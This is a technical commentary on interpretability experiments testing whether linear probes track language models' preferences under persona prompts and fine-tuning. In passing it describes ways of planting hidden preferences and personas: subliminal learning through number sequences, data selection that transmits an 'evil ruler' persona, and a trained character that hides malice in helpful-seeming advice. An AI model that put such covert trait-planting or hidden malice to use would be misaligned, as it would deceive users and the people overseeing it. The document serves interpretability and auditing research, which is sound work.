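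Gilg and colleagues answer mainly with the conflict and opposing prompts. If the prompt is "You love math; you find cheese tedious" and the task is a maths problem about cheese, doing the task satisfies one half of the prompt and goes against the other. The prompt doesn't specify how to weigh the two, so they argue that the probe must be tracking how the model itself weighs them.

The premise that instructions leave the trade-off open is plausible. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models personas whose instructions specified preferences, then estimated the models' actual preferences from games and direct elicitation. The estimates broadly followed the instructions but differed from the intended targets, more in some models than in others.

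The correlation of 0.88 is weaker support for the rest of the reply, because the targeted tasks include those that match only one half of the prompt. A made-up example shows why this matters. Under "You love cheese; you find math tedious", suppose the behavioural changes are +0.8 for a story about cheese, −0.5 for a maths problem about cats and +0.3 for a maths problem about cheese. Under the partner prompt the signs reverse. Now take a crude probe that adds 0.6 for whatever the prompt says the model loves and subtracts 0.6 for whatever it finds tedious:

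| Task | Behavioural change | Crude probe change |
|---|---|---|
| Story about cheese | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Maths problem about cats | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Maths problem about cheese | +0.3 | 0 |

The correlation across both prompts is about 0.93, even though the crude probe registers nothing for the one task that involves a conflict. The informative figure would be the correlation over only those tasks where both halves of the prompt apply.

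Even a good result on those tasks would not rule out a subtler version of the objection. Following a vague instruction takes judgement, and a model could represent degrees of fit between a task and its instructions. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar problem in a warm-up experiment. They told Gemma that it was opposite day and to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After a few example answers, their first "factuality" direction reversed, with false answers scoring as factual. They suspected that the direction had been tracking the behaviour the model took to be correct, which in ordinary conversation means answering factually. The preference vector could have the same problem, since the task a helpful assistant favours is usually also the appropriate one. Gilg and colleagues have further evidence from steering and from models with a character trained into their weights,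 but they accept that it does not rule out every explanation based on instruction-following or on how salient a task is in its context.

An experimenter could set a stated taste against an instruction with a prompt such as "You hate cheese, but always choose the task about cheese." The model should then choose the cheese tasks, and the utilities fitted to its choices will be high for those tasks. If the probe's score for cheese tasks rises, the probe is tracking what the model will choose, whatever the reason. If the score falls, the probe is tracking the stated taste, and it will predict the choices badly because it distinguishes liking a task from being told to choose it.

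*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the natural preferences of five frontier models among 72 possible donation recipients, then looked for effects in separate queries that never told the models to act on those preferences. Rankings from pairwise choices correlated with direct rankings at 0.91 to 0.92. When asked to rank the recipients alphabetically, the models did so almost perfectly, which shows that they could follow a ranking instruction. The alphabetical order was unrelated to the preferred one, so the preference rankings were not just alphabetical.

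The preferences carried over to some behaviours but not others. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' advice matched their own preferences at correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest, because the question is close to the original one and the prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The refusals are better evidence, because all five models more often refused to advise when the choice involved recipients they liked less, and nothing in the prompt instructed them to do so.

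Slama and colleagues also told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models scored higher for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point (88.9% against 89.5% in one of them). Another model showed the reverse pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, the experiment detected no effect, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. *Value Leakage* (2026) later reported that models' persistence in an agentic task did depend on who would receive the donation, so the question is still open.

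This method only partly works for preferences stated in a prompt. Such a preference disappears with the prompt, so the experimenter cannot measure it in one conversation and look for its effects in another. But the experimenter can keep the statement in the prompt and measure something it doesn't ask for, such as whether a model told that it hates cheese refuses more requests about cheese. An increase in refusals would be hard to explain as obedience to an implied order about which task to choose. Finding no effect would be much weaker evidence, especially for accuracy, which even natural preferences barely affected in the reading test.

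## Implanting a full set of preferences with a persona prompt

"You adore cheese" concerns only a handful of tasks. A persona prompt describes a whole character in a paragraph, and the model then has to choose between thousands of tasks that the paragraph never mentions. One of the prompts that Gilg and colleagues use begins "Effort is your enemy" and describes a slacker who would rather do ten easy tasks than one hard one. When Gemma plays this character, its three favourite tasks include a true-or-false question about whether sharks are mammals. When it plays a mathematician, its favourites include a problem about two colliding steel balls, and its least favourites include a story about a dog and a cat who become best friends. (These lists cover only the half of the tasks whose utilities are best measured.)

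Some of these preferences don't depend on a task's topic. The slacker cares how much work a task takes, and the contrarian's prompt says to want whatever most people would not choose. A probe that only matched words in the prompt to words in the task would have trouble predicting either character's preferences.

A persona prompt does not replace every preference. The slacker's three least favourite tasks are all harmful requests, and so are the default Assistant's, although the slacker prompt doesn't mention harm. Gemma seems to keep much of its default behaviour on matters the persona description doesn't cover. This overlap between the persona's preferences and the default ones can make a probe look better than it is.

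### Six characters chosen by their utilities

Gilg and colleagues wanted characters whose preferences differ from the Assistant's and from one another's. If all the characters had liked similar tasks, success on six would have been little more informative than success on one. The researchers started with fifteen persona prompts and measured Gemma's utilities for the same 500 tasks under each, and again with no prompt. To group similar personas, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the 16 lists of utilities differ most. They took one persona from each group, and treated two personas as redundant if their utilities correlated above 0.75.

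Five of the final personas are the mathematician, the slacker, the contrarian, a strategist who wants power over others, and an "evil" persona called Damien Kross, for whom cruelty is an end in itself. The sixth, Aura, is an AI that believes it has subjective experiences. The researchers measured Aura separately and found its utilities correlated at 0.79 with a poet persona's, so they used Aura to represent that part of the range.

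The selection rule uses only utilities, so it does not favour personas on which the probe works well. When Gilg and colleagues measured the personas again on all 6,000 tasks, correlations between pairs of personas ranged from −0.27 (slacker and evil) to +0.51 (mathematician and strategist). The evil persona was the only one in the original sweep whose utilities correlated negatively with the Assistant's. In the main experiment, that correlation was −0.146. A complete reversal would give −1, so the evil persona's ranking is closer to unrelated to the Assistant's than to its opposite.

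### The utility-correlation baseline

Transfer is how well a probe trained in one condition predicts utilities in another from that second condition's activations. It can be measured by the correlation r between the probe's scores and the second condition's utilities, but r can be high even if the persona doesn't affect the scores. For example, if a persona's utilities correlate at 0.80 with the Assistant's, a probe that gave each task its Assistant utility regardless of the persona prompt would have an r of 0.80.

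Gilg and colleagues therefore compare r with the correlation between the two conditions' utilities, which is the utility-correlation baseline. If uA stands for the Assistant's utilities, uP for the persona's and s for the probe's scores on the persona's activations, the quantity of interest is

gap = r(s, uP) − r(uA, uP)

For the evil persona, the Assistant probe beat the baseline by 0.389, with an r of +0.243 against −0.146. That r is low, since the probe's scores account for only about 6% of the variation in the persona's utilities, but a probe that repeated the Assistant's preferences would have ranked the tasks slightly the wrong way round. The Assistant probe also beat the baseline for each of the other five personas.

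Judging the result requires both the gap and the baseline, because the baseline limits how large the gap can be. A persona with a baseline of 0.80 can have a gap of at most 0.20, whereas the evil persona can have a gap of up to 1.146. A small gap for a persona that resembles the Assistant therefore doesn't mean that the probe tracks it worse.

Gilg and colleagues treat the baseline as an upper bound for a probe that merely predicts what the Assistant would prefer. That is right for a probe that copies the Assistant's utilities perfectly, but the real probe correlates with them at 0.867, and its errors could in principle resemble another persona's preferences. If a probe's scores f stay the same whatever persona is active, the rules of correlation allow

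r(f, uP) ≤ r(f, uA) · r(uA, uP) + √( (1 − r(f, uA)²)(1 − r(uA, uP)²) )

For the evil persona, this gives −0.127 + 0.493, or about 0.37. A probe whose scores never changed could therefore reach a correlation of +0.243, but only if a large part of its errors about the Assistant matched a sadist's preferences. If its errors were unrelated to those preferences, its correlation would be about −0.13. Such a match is unlikely for one persona and even less likely for six. Researchers could rule it out by scoring every task without a persona prompt and correlating those scores with each persona's utilities.

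### Transfer between every pair of personas

Gilg and colleagues also trained a separate probe on Gemma for each of the seven personas, including the Assistant, and applied each probe to the other six. This gives 42 pairs of a source persona, which supplied the probe, and a target persona, which supplied the activations and utilities. In all 42, r was positive and exceeded the baseline. The average r was about 0.44 and hardly changed between layers 25 and 53, so the result doesn't depend on using layer 32.

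The probes are far from interchangeable, though. For a typical pair of personas, transfer differs by 0.19 between the two directions. The largest difference, 0.45, is between the evil persona and the mathematician. The baseline can't explain these differences, because the correlation between two lists of utilities is the same in both directions.

The transfer score for a given target depends a good deal on which persona supplied the probe. The contrarian's probe transfers best at every layer tested, although it predicts its own persona least accurately, while the slacker's transfers worst at every layer and predicts its own persona most accurately. If all seven probes had found the same direction, the scores would probably still be somewhat asymmetric, since that direction might predict one persona's utilities better than another's, but the score for a given target would not depend on the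 source of the probe.

One possible explanation is that the slacker's preferences are easy to predict from a description of the task. A probe that measured how long a task looks would predict the slacker's preferences well but be of little use for other personas. The contrarian's preferences don't follow such a simple property, so its probe may have to rely on something more general. Gilg and colleagues haven't tested this explanation, but the pattern is a reason not to choose a probe by how well it fits the condition it was trained on.

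The probes' weights also look very different. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, averages 0.09 between probes for different personas. The highest value is 0.31, between the strategist and the mathematician. Two random directions in 5,376 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero, so 0.09 is more than chance would usually give, but still small.

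Gilg and colleagues argue that low cosines between probes are not evidence of different underlying features, and the mathematics supports this. Suppose two entries of the activation always have the same value. A probe with weights (1, 0) on those entries and a probe with weights (0, 1) then give identical scores, although their cosine is 0. The relevant comparison is how closely the scores agree on real activations, which depends on how the entries vary together.

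Still, this doesn't establish that the personas' probes measure the same thing. The Assistant's probes at adjacent later layers have cosines of 0.8 or more, so redundancy between entries doesn't always lead to very different weights. However, adjacent layers have similar activations and their probes share the same training utilities, which makes high cosines more likely. A better comparison would train two probes for the same persona on separate halves of the tasks. If their cosine were also near 0.09, the low cosines between personas would be very weak evidence that their probes measure different things.

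### The bias towards the training persona

When a probe trained on one persona is applied to another, its scores could wrongly resemble the preferences of the persona it was trained on, or those of the Assistant regardless of which persona it was trained on. Resembling the Assistant's preferences would fit the view, nicknamed the "Shoggoth" in the field, that every persona is a mask worn by a single underlying agent.

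Gilg and colleagues compared these possibilities in the 30 combinations that don't involve the Assistant. The scores had an average correlation of 0.674 with the source persona's utilities and 0.375 with the Assistant's. Some of this correlation could arise because the source and target personas like the same tasks, so the researchers also computed partial correlations, which remove whatever the target's utilities can predict. These were 0.672 for the source persona and 0.293 for the Assistant, and the source persona's was higher in all 30 combinations.

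On the same 30 combinations, the scores correlated at only 0.43 with the preferences of the persona that Gemma was playing. So if researchers apply the strategist's probe to the slacker's activations, for example, the scores will probably look more like a strategist's preferences than a slacker's. The persona prompt changes the scores enough to beat the baseline, but a large part of each score seems to depend on the task alone.

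The scores showed little sign of a special pull towards the Assistant. The researchers removed the part of the scores that the source's and target's utilities could predict, then checked which other personas the rest resembled. It resembled the mathematician most and the Assistant second, though the Assistant's lead over Aura and the strategist was within noise. This is evidence against an underlying agent with the Assistant's preferences, but it doesn't rule out one with other preferences, because the experiment compared the scores only with the seven personas.

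### Reversing harm and truth

Gilg and colleagues also tested a preference that the evil persona should reverse, because a correlation over 1,000 varied tasks doesn't show which preferences the probe tracks. They took about 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each as a benign request on the same topic. They then placed a prewritten answer in the tested model's turn, harmful for the harmful request and benign for the benign one, and applied the probe at the end of that answer. Subtracting the benign score from the harmful score within each pair removes most of the effect of topic.

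Under the default Assistant on Gemma, the average difference was −4.52, so harmful answers scored lower. Under the evil persona it was +1.15, so they scored higher. The text-encoder probe's difference was −3.23 by default and −1.01 with the evil prompt included in the text, so it still scored harmful answers lower.

The encoder's score did respond to the prompt, losing about 69% of its original difference between harmful and benign items. The preference vector's difference reversed, reaching a quarter of its original size in the opposite direction. Gilg and colleagues therefore say the preference vector is distinguished by the size of its shift, not by an evaluative property that the encoder completely lacks. The Aura prompt, another control, has nothing to do with cruelty, but it also reduced the difference between harmful and benign items, without reversing it. Some of the evil persona's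 effect may therefore be common to persona prompts.

The evil prompt cleanly reverses the difference only on Gemma, and only at the end of the model's answer. At the end of the user's request, it brings the difference close to zero on both Gemma and Qwen but doesn't reverse it. The same happens on Qwen at the end of the answer.

This complicates the transfer result, because the r of +0.243 comes from Gemma's activations at the end of the user's request. At that point the probe still scores harmful requests slightly below their benign versions, even though the prompt describes someone who enjoys causing harm. So the probe's success with the evil persona must come largely from other comparisons, perhaps between a harmful request and a maths problem or between two benign tasks.

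The truth test gave a similar result. Under a prompt describing a compulsive liar, Cohen's d on Gemma at the end of the user's request fell from about +1.9 (true claims scored higher) to −1.84 (false claims scored higher). Lying prompts also reversed Gemma's scores at the end of the model's answer. The effects on Qwen were smaller, and Aura again weakened the separation between true and false claims without reversing it.

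The truth reversal is larger than the harm reversal, but it is weaker evidence that the direction is evaluative. The encoder's ranking of true and false claims also reversed under an instruction to lie. The harm reversal on Gemma is the clearest result that the encoder does not reproduce.

Gilg and colleagues also tested political statements, using survey questions rewritten as first-person claims. On Qwen, switching between Democrat and Republican prompts cleanly reversed which side's claims scored higher. On Gemma, the probe separated the two sides' claims widely under the Democrat prompt but hardly at all under the Republican one. Qwen's probe can therefore reverse cleanly, so its failure to reverse on harm needs another explanation.

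These reversals also don't rule out that the direction encodes how well something fits the model's instructions, since a harmful answer fits the Damien Kross persona and a false statement fits the persona of a compulsive liar.

### An earlier sadist with a different result

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* also tested a sadist called Damien Kross on Gemma. The Assistant probe failed on this persona, scoring −0.16, compared with 0.74 for a practical Midwesterner, 0.73 for an aesthete and 0.38 for a villain called Mortivex. The sadist's favourite topic by far was harmful requests. If the sadist's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at about −0.146, as in the later experiment, a probe that repeated the Assistant's preferences would get roughly the same score.

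The two experiments differ in at least these ways:

| | Earlier report | Gilg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks used to fit the probe | 10,000 | 4,000, with 1,000 more to set the penalty |
| Layer | 31 | 32 |
| Token | The marker that opens the model's turn | The marker that closes the user's turn |
| Tasks used to measure the persona's utilities | 2,500 | 6,000, with 1,000 of them held out for testing |
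| r on the sadist | −0.16 | +0.243 |

The earlier report abbreviates its prompt, so the exact wording may differ too. It is unknown which of these differences, if any, changed the sign, but sampling error is too small to explain a difference of 0.4. Until the cause is known, the positive result for the evil persona should be considered less reliable than an r computed on 1,000 tasks would normally be.

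In the earlier report, a probe trained on the villain predicted the sadist's utilities with a correlation of 0.68, in a smaller experiment with 2,000 training tasks and 250 test tasks. The report presents this as evidence of some shared evaluative structure. But a villain who enjoys manipulation and a sadist who enjoys suffering may like many of the same tasks, so a probe that only reproduced the villain's preferences could also score well. The result supports shared structure only to the extent that 0.68 exceeds the correlation between the two characters' utilities.

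### How much the personas share

Gilg and colleagues have made their central claim more cautious. In the abstract listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they call the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In the latest version, they claim only that some preference information transfers between personas.

The weaker claim fits the evidence better. The average transfer of 0.44 corresponds to less than a fifth of the variation in the target's utilities, while "largely shared" suggests that most of what determines a persona's preferences is common to all personas. The scores also resemble the source persona's preferences more than the target's. These findings all come from prompted personas on Gemma, but a sadist persona that the researchers trained into Qwen's weights showed almost no transfer.

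Even perfect transfer would not show that the personas use the same mechanism. A probe measures what information is available at one point in the network, and different computations can leave the same information there. Poor transfer wouldn't prove that the mechanisms differ, either, because even if one mechanism computed every persona's preferences, the prompt could distort the probe's scores by changing other features to which the probe gives weight.

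The results support an overlap between personas that goes beyond similar preferences. Gemma's activations change with the persona along directions that probes for other personas can use. This overlap appears to affect Gemma's choices, since steering along the Assistant's preference vector shifts the choices of every persona tested. A probe also transfers better when it is trained on several personas, as expected if each persona's data combined a common signal with its own peculiarities.

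Work by Lampinen and colleagues suggests that a model's current role affects more than its preferences. They had Gemma 3 27B process a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The scores for questions about consciousness on their "factuality" direction moved back and forth as the model's part alternated between the two sides. They attribute these shifts to role-play rather than changed beliefs, because a lasting change in belief would not reverse with every change of speaker.

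The direction was not especially fragile. After the opposite-day prompt reversed their first version, they refitted it on ordinary questions and the same questions under that prompt, so that it had to separate true from false answers in both. The new direction still reversed during other conversations, including the one that begins with the spiritual power of chakras and leads the model to describe itself as a god. By the end of that conversation, Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras had fallen from 77.8% to 0%. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%, and the factuality scores for those questions stayed roughly the same.

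This is a defect in a truth probe, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who is speaking. A preference probe is supposed to change when the character changes, so the same flexibility in the model's representations can count in its favour. But it also removes a reason to trust the probe in unfamiliar roles. A direction that kept its meaning under one kind of prompt lost it in a conversation that the researchers had not trained on. The preference vector could likewise measure favourability for the Assistant and the mathematician but something else for a character further from its training data. Lampinen and colleagues tested few conversations and did not establish how the representations change, so their results show only that this is a real possibility.

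Their finding that playing a role shifts Gemma's representations more than reading a story does may also explain why the harm scores reverse only after the answer. At the end of the user's request, Gemma has only read a description of Damien Kross. By the end of a harmful answer, it has, as far as the text shows, behaved like him. The truth scores don't fit this explanation, since the liar prompt reversed them on Gemma before the model had answered.

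## Implanting preferences by fine-tuning

A persona prompt is part of the model's input, so a probe may be responding to the description of a character rather than to the character's preferences. Fine-tuning can implant preferences without a description in the prompt. The original and fine-tuned models can then process the same task text, and any difference between their activations must come from the weights. A text encoder's score for a task can't change between the two models, because the encoder's input is the same.

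Fine-tuning gives an experimenter less control than prompting does. The experimenter chooses the training data but not what the model learns from it. The new weights also affect how the model processes every text, including texts unrelated to the implant.

### Transcripts and documents

The most direct training data is examples of the wanted behaviour. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained models to make choices resembling those of people with depression or paranoia. For each pattern, they used another language model to write 1,000 examples. Each example describes an everyday situation, such as a friend cancelling plans, and lists two healthy and two unhealthy responses. The fine-tuned model's target output was only the number of an unhealthy response, so it was never trained to write gloomy or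 suspicious text.

The training prompts were instructions to pick an unhealthy response, so a model could do well on them just by obeying. Milano and Marocco therefore tested which words the models used to complete phrases such as "I feel", and how much probability they gave to the more severe answers on clinical questionnaires. In both models tested, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, training increased the probability of negative or threatening words. For comparison, they trained models to pick the healthy responses. One of these models completed "I feel" with "grateful" 40% of the time. This comparison helps separate the effect of learning unhealthy choices from the effect of training on multiple-choice questions.

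Synthetic documents describe a trait instead of demonstrating it. To implant a liking for cheese, an experimenter could train the model on invented news articles reporting that AI assistants love cheese. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) mention earlier work that changed an assistant's apparent beliefs with documents implying that AI assistants held those beliefs.

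Developers appear to use documents for similar purposes. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, Anthropic confirmed that it had trained its Claude models on a document explaining who Claude should be and why. A researcher had already extracted long passages of it from one of the models, so that model had memorised the text, but a model can recite a description of a character without behaving like that character. To check whether documents have implanted a preference, an experimenter has to test behaviour that the documents describe but never demonstrate, such as choosing a task about cheese over another task.

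### Character training

Character training is how AI companies shape the personality of their assistants. Maiya and colleagues published the first open version, with 11 characters for each of three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each character starts from a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

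Training then has two stages. In the first, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher. It answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the model being trained (the student) answers the same prompts without it. The teacher's answer always counts as the better one. The researchers train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. For each pair, let

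ρ = change in log P(better answer) − change in log P(worse answer)

where both changes are relative to the student before training. DPO minimises

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−βρ)) )

Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start of training, ρ is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. When ρ reaches 30, the loss is about 0.05. If both answers in a pair are 300 tokens long, a ρ of 30 requires an average change of only 0.1 per token in the difference between their log probabilities, which many small changes in wording can produce.

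In the second stage, the student produces its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also holds 2,000 conversations with itself, playing the same character on both sides. The researchers then train it to reproduce these 12,000 transcripts, which is meant to add details of the character that the constitution leaves out. Both stages use LoRA. *Persona Cartography* later adapted the method to train the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion, as separate adjustments to a model.

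Among other checks on the characters, Maiya and colleagues measured a kind of revealed preference. They told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which, and then to answer an ordinary user's request. A judge model read the answer and decided which trait the model had adopted. From 25,000 such judgements, they computed an Elo score for each of about 150 traits. Elo scores work much like utilities, because the difference between two traits' scores predicts which one the model will adopt. The three models' trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also taught the characters, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may make the evaluation circular.

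They also tried to make the models drop the character by adding instructions, such as to ignore any role-play and answer genuinely, then used a separate classifier to identify the character from the answer. On average, the models kept trained characters better than characters created by a system prompt or by steering. In another test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model answered the follow-up "Tell me more". For Llama, the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every character correctly, was 0.79 after the first training stage and 0.95 after both stages.

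These checks mostly concern how the model talks. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that character training changes how a model speaks more than what it says. When they asked five trained versions of Llama where to buy steroids, all five declined, each in a different style. A sarcastic Llama may therefore choose almost the same tasks as the original. Testing a preference probe requires knowing how much the task choices have changed, which trait scores don't measure.

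Training Llama to adopt the misaligned character, which hides malice in apparently helpful advice, also lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 67.4% to 53.9%. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the drop may be by design, because the constitution encourages misleading answers. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model prefers wrong answers or has become worse at finding right ones.

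### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a preference from training data that doesn't mention it. In the best-known demonstration, by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a teacher model that preferred owls generated sequences of seemingly random numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that the student started from the same base model as the teacher.

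Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (*Distill to Detect*, 2026) used a related method to build models with hidden preferences that auditors could try to find. The teacher's system prompt instructs it to always name the owl as its favourite animal. The student answers prompts unrelated to animals, and training moves its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. The answers contain nothing about owls, so the preference has to pass through small differences in probability. Talaei and colleagues used the same method to implant a preference for the soft drink Fanta.

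Such an implant is checked with two rates. The preference rate is how often the target word appears in answers to 50 questions on the topic, such as "What is your favorite animal?" The leakage rate is how often it appears in answers to 60 open-ended questions on other subjects. The model is taken from partway through training, when the preference rate is already high but the leakage rate is still about the same as at the start.

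Aden-Ali and colleagues produced a similar effect without asking a teacher to write anything. They took a standard dataset of better and worse answers and kept only some of the pairs. To score a pair, they ask how much a system prompt s would increase the teacher's preference for the better answer:

w = [log P(better | s) − log P(worse | s)] − [log P(better) − log P(worse)]

The method scores each pair of answers by how much the prompt raises the teacher's difference in log probability between them, divided by the number of tokens in both answers. It keeps the pairs with the highest positive scores and trains a student on them with DPO. For example, if the prompt raises the difference from 4 to 5 for a pair with 200 tokens, the pair scores 0.005. That effect is far too small to notice in a single pair, but the effects all point the same way and add up. A student trained on one selected subset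 answered mainly in Spanish, even though the subset contained no Spanish. The method also transferred preferences for particular animals and an "evil ruler" persona, and it worked when the teacher and student came from different model families.

The explanation offered by Aden-Ali and colleagues is that system prompts have an approximately linear effect on log probabilities. If ψ(s) is a vector for the system prompt and φ is a vector for a user's prompt together with an answer, then

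log P(answer | s, prompt) ≈ ψ(s)·φ(prompt, answer)

Training takes place without a system prompt, so on this account it mainly changes the vector for "no system prompt". Every selected pair favours the answers that s would favour, so that vector moves towards ψ(s) and the student behaves increasingly as if it had the prompt. This account concerns only the model's outputs, not whether the student's activations also resemble those of a prompted model.

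Subliminal training would be useful for testing a preference probe because the training data contains no praise of owls. If a model is instead trained on thousands of enthusiastic passages about cheese, the probe might score cheese tasks higher only because the model associates cheese with enthusiastic language. But counting the word "owl" in the student's answers measures a stated preference. The teacher was only prompted on what to answer, and the student may have learned to name owls without becoming any more likely to choose tasks about them.

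### Characters trained into Llama

The idea of testing the preference probe on trained characters came from a comment on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* pointing out that the models from *Open Character Training* were available to download. The report's author had planned to do his own fine-tuning. He soon replied that the probes consistently beat the utility-correlation baseline but did less well on characters unlike the Assistant. He didn't yet have access to the misaligned character.

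Gilg and colleagues later reported the full test. They measured utilities for 1,000 tasks on the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on each character. They then trained a probe on the original model's activations and utilities and applied it to each character's activations, with no persona prompt. The probe beat the utility-correlation baseline for 11 characters out of 11. The misaligned character had the largest gain. Its utilities correlated with the original model's at −0.14, and the probe's r was 0.25. (The caption could also mean that 0.25 is the gain, in which case r would be about 0.11.)

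The text refers to 11 characters plus a misaligned one, which would make 12, but names only 10 besides the misaligned one. Maiya and colleagues list 11 in total, including the misaligned one. Gilg and colleagues most likely tested 10 ordinary characters and the misaligned one, which fits the reported 11 out of 11.

The choice of layer is a more serious issue. Gilg and colleagues tried five layers and report the win on each character using the layer that worked best for that character. With 1,000 tasks, chance moves a correlation near zero by about 0.03, and the best of five independent attempts would on average be about 0.04 too high. Layers of one network are far from independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller. This inflation can't account for the result on the misaligned character, but it could turn a tie into a narrow win on a character whose baseline was already high. Choosing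 the layer this way also requires already knowing the character's utilities.

Measurement noise can favour the probe too. The baseline is the correlation between two sets of measured utilities, and noise in either set lowers it. A probe trained on many tasks averages out some of the noise in the original model's utilities, so it could slightly beat the baseline while only reproducing the original model's preferences. Suppose two measurements of the original model's utilities would correlate at 0.7, and the baseline for some character is 0.60. A probe that perfectly recovered the original model's true utilities would then have an r of 0.60/√0.7, or about 0.72, without responding to the character. Real probes also make errors, which lower r. Still, narrowly beating the baseline on characters that resemble the original model is weak evidence that the probe tracks those characters' preferences.

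The misaligned character provides much better evidence. Averaging out noise would make a negative correlation more negative, so it can't explain a positive one. Some part of the probe's score must match the misaligned character's preferences and not the original model's. As with the prompted personas, researchers would still need the probe's scores on the original model to rule out that this match existed before training.

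Gilg and colleagues also use this experiment to argue that the probe doesn't just measure compliance with a persona prompt, since the experiment didn't use one. That is a good argument against the narrow objection, but character training teaches the model a role, so the probe might still measure how appropriate a task is for that role.

### A sadist trained into Qwen

The other experiment with a trained character had a very different result. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, using 1,485 examples. Half were answers in the sadist's character, produced using *Persona Vectors*, a method for finding directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil. The other half, included to keep the model coherent, were medical and financial answers from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model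 malicious more generally. Only half of the sadist examples included the sadist's persona prompt, so that the model would learn to be a sadist without it.

The implant changed the model's behaviour. The trained model picked the harmful task 78% of the time and refused only 4% of the time. Its scores on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic stayed within about a point of the original model's. In its measured utilities, harmful requests were among the highest-ranked topics and mathematics ranked last.

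A new probe trained on the sadist's own activations and utilities had an r of 0.71 and a pairwise accuracy of 66%. The activations therefore contain a good deal of linear information about the sadist's preferences, though the r was lower than the 0.94 for the Assistant on the same model. Gilg and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a smaller test set and to noise from refusals, but neither seems likely to explain much of it. A smaller test set makes r less precise but doesn't systematically lower it, and this model rarely refused.

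Gilg and colleagues then tested each probe on the other persona's utilities, using 1,207 tasks that they had measured in both conditions. The Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities with an r of −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's with an r of +0.05. The standard error is about 0.03, so the −0.10 is probably a real negative correlation, while the +0.05 could easily be chance. They call this a clear negative result and suggest that fine-tuning may have installed preferences that the model represents at least partly differently from the Assistant's.

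### What to compare the null result with

Gilg and colleagues show how low these correlations are by comparing them with a typical range of 0.4 to 0.7 for prompted personas. But that range comes from a different model, Gemma, and is high even for Gemma. Transfer there averaged about 0.44 across all pairs of prompted personas, so a good many pairs must fall below 0.4. The closest counterpart to the trained sadist is Gemma's prompted sadist, Damien Kross. The Assistant's probe had an r of +0.243 for Kross in the main experiment and −0.16 in the earlier one. The trained sadist's result of −0.10 lies between the two.

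The appropriate baseline for the trained sadist is the correlation between its utilities and the Assistant's. The appendix that describes the experiment doesn't report it. Topics that the Assistant avoids became the sadist's favourites, so it may well be negative, but topic averages don't determine the correlation across tasks. The gap between the probe's r and the baseline depends heavily on this missing number:

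| Correlation between the two sets of utilities | Gap for the Assistant's probe on the sadist (r = −0.10) | Gap for the sadist's probe on the Assistant (r = +0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| −0.146, as for the prompted sadist on Gemma | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| −0.50 | +0.40 | +0.55 |

In the last case, the Assistant's probe would beat the baseline by as much as it did for the prompted sadist on Gemma. The null result would then count as a success by the standard that Gilg and colleagues use elsewhere. They have released their code, and anyone with the two sets of fitted utilities could compute the correlation in seconds.

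However, a large gap wouldn't show that the probe tracks the trained sadist's preferences, because random scores can also beat a negative baseline. If fine-tuning disturbed the activations so badly that the Assistant's probe gave random scores, its r would be about 0, which is 0.50 above a baseline of −0.50. The results for Gemma's prompted sadist in the main experiment and for Llama's misaligned character don't have this problem, because the probe's r was positive in both cases and noise can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one. The trained sadist's r is negative, so a strongly negative baseline would show only that the scores had moved away from the Assistant's preferences, not that they had moved towards the sadist's.

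A partial correlation could distinguish these cases. Let s be the Assistant probe's scores on the sadist's activations, uA the Assistant's utilities, uS the sadist's, and b the correlation between uA and uS. The agreement between the scores and the sadist's utilities, after removing what the Assistant's utilities predict, is

( r(s, uS) − b·r(s, uA) ) / √( (1 − r(s, uA)²)(1 − b²) )

Researchers need both b and r(s, uA) to interpret r(s, uS). Suppose b = −0.50 and r(s, uS) = −0.10. If the scores are just the Assistant's preferences with a lot of noise added, r(s, uA) will be about 0.20 and the partial correlation will be 0. If r(s, uA) is 0.60, the partial correlation is about 0.29, which would mean the scores also contain information about the sadist's preferences.

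### Separating the weights from the prompt

The appendix presents the experiment as a test of a persona stored in the weights, but the sadist's persona prompt was also present when the researchers measured its utilities and recorded the activations used to train its probe. The two conditions therefore differ in both weights and text, which loses the main advantage of fine-tuning, that the text can stay the same. The prompt could have caused some or all of the failure to transfer.

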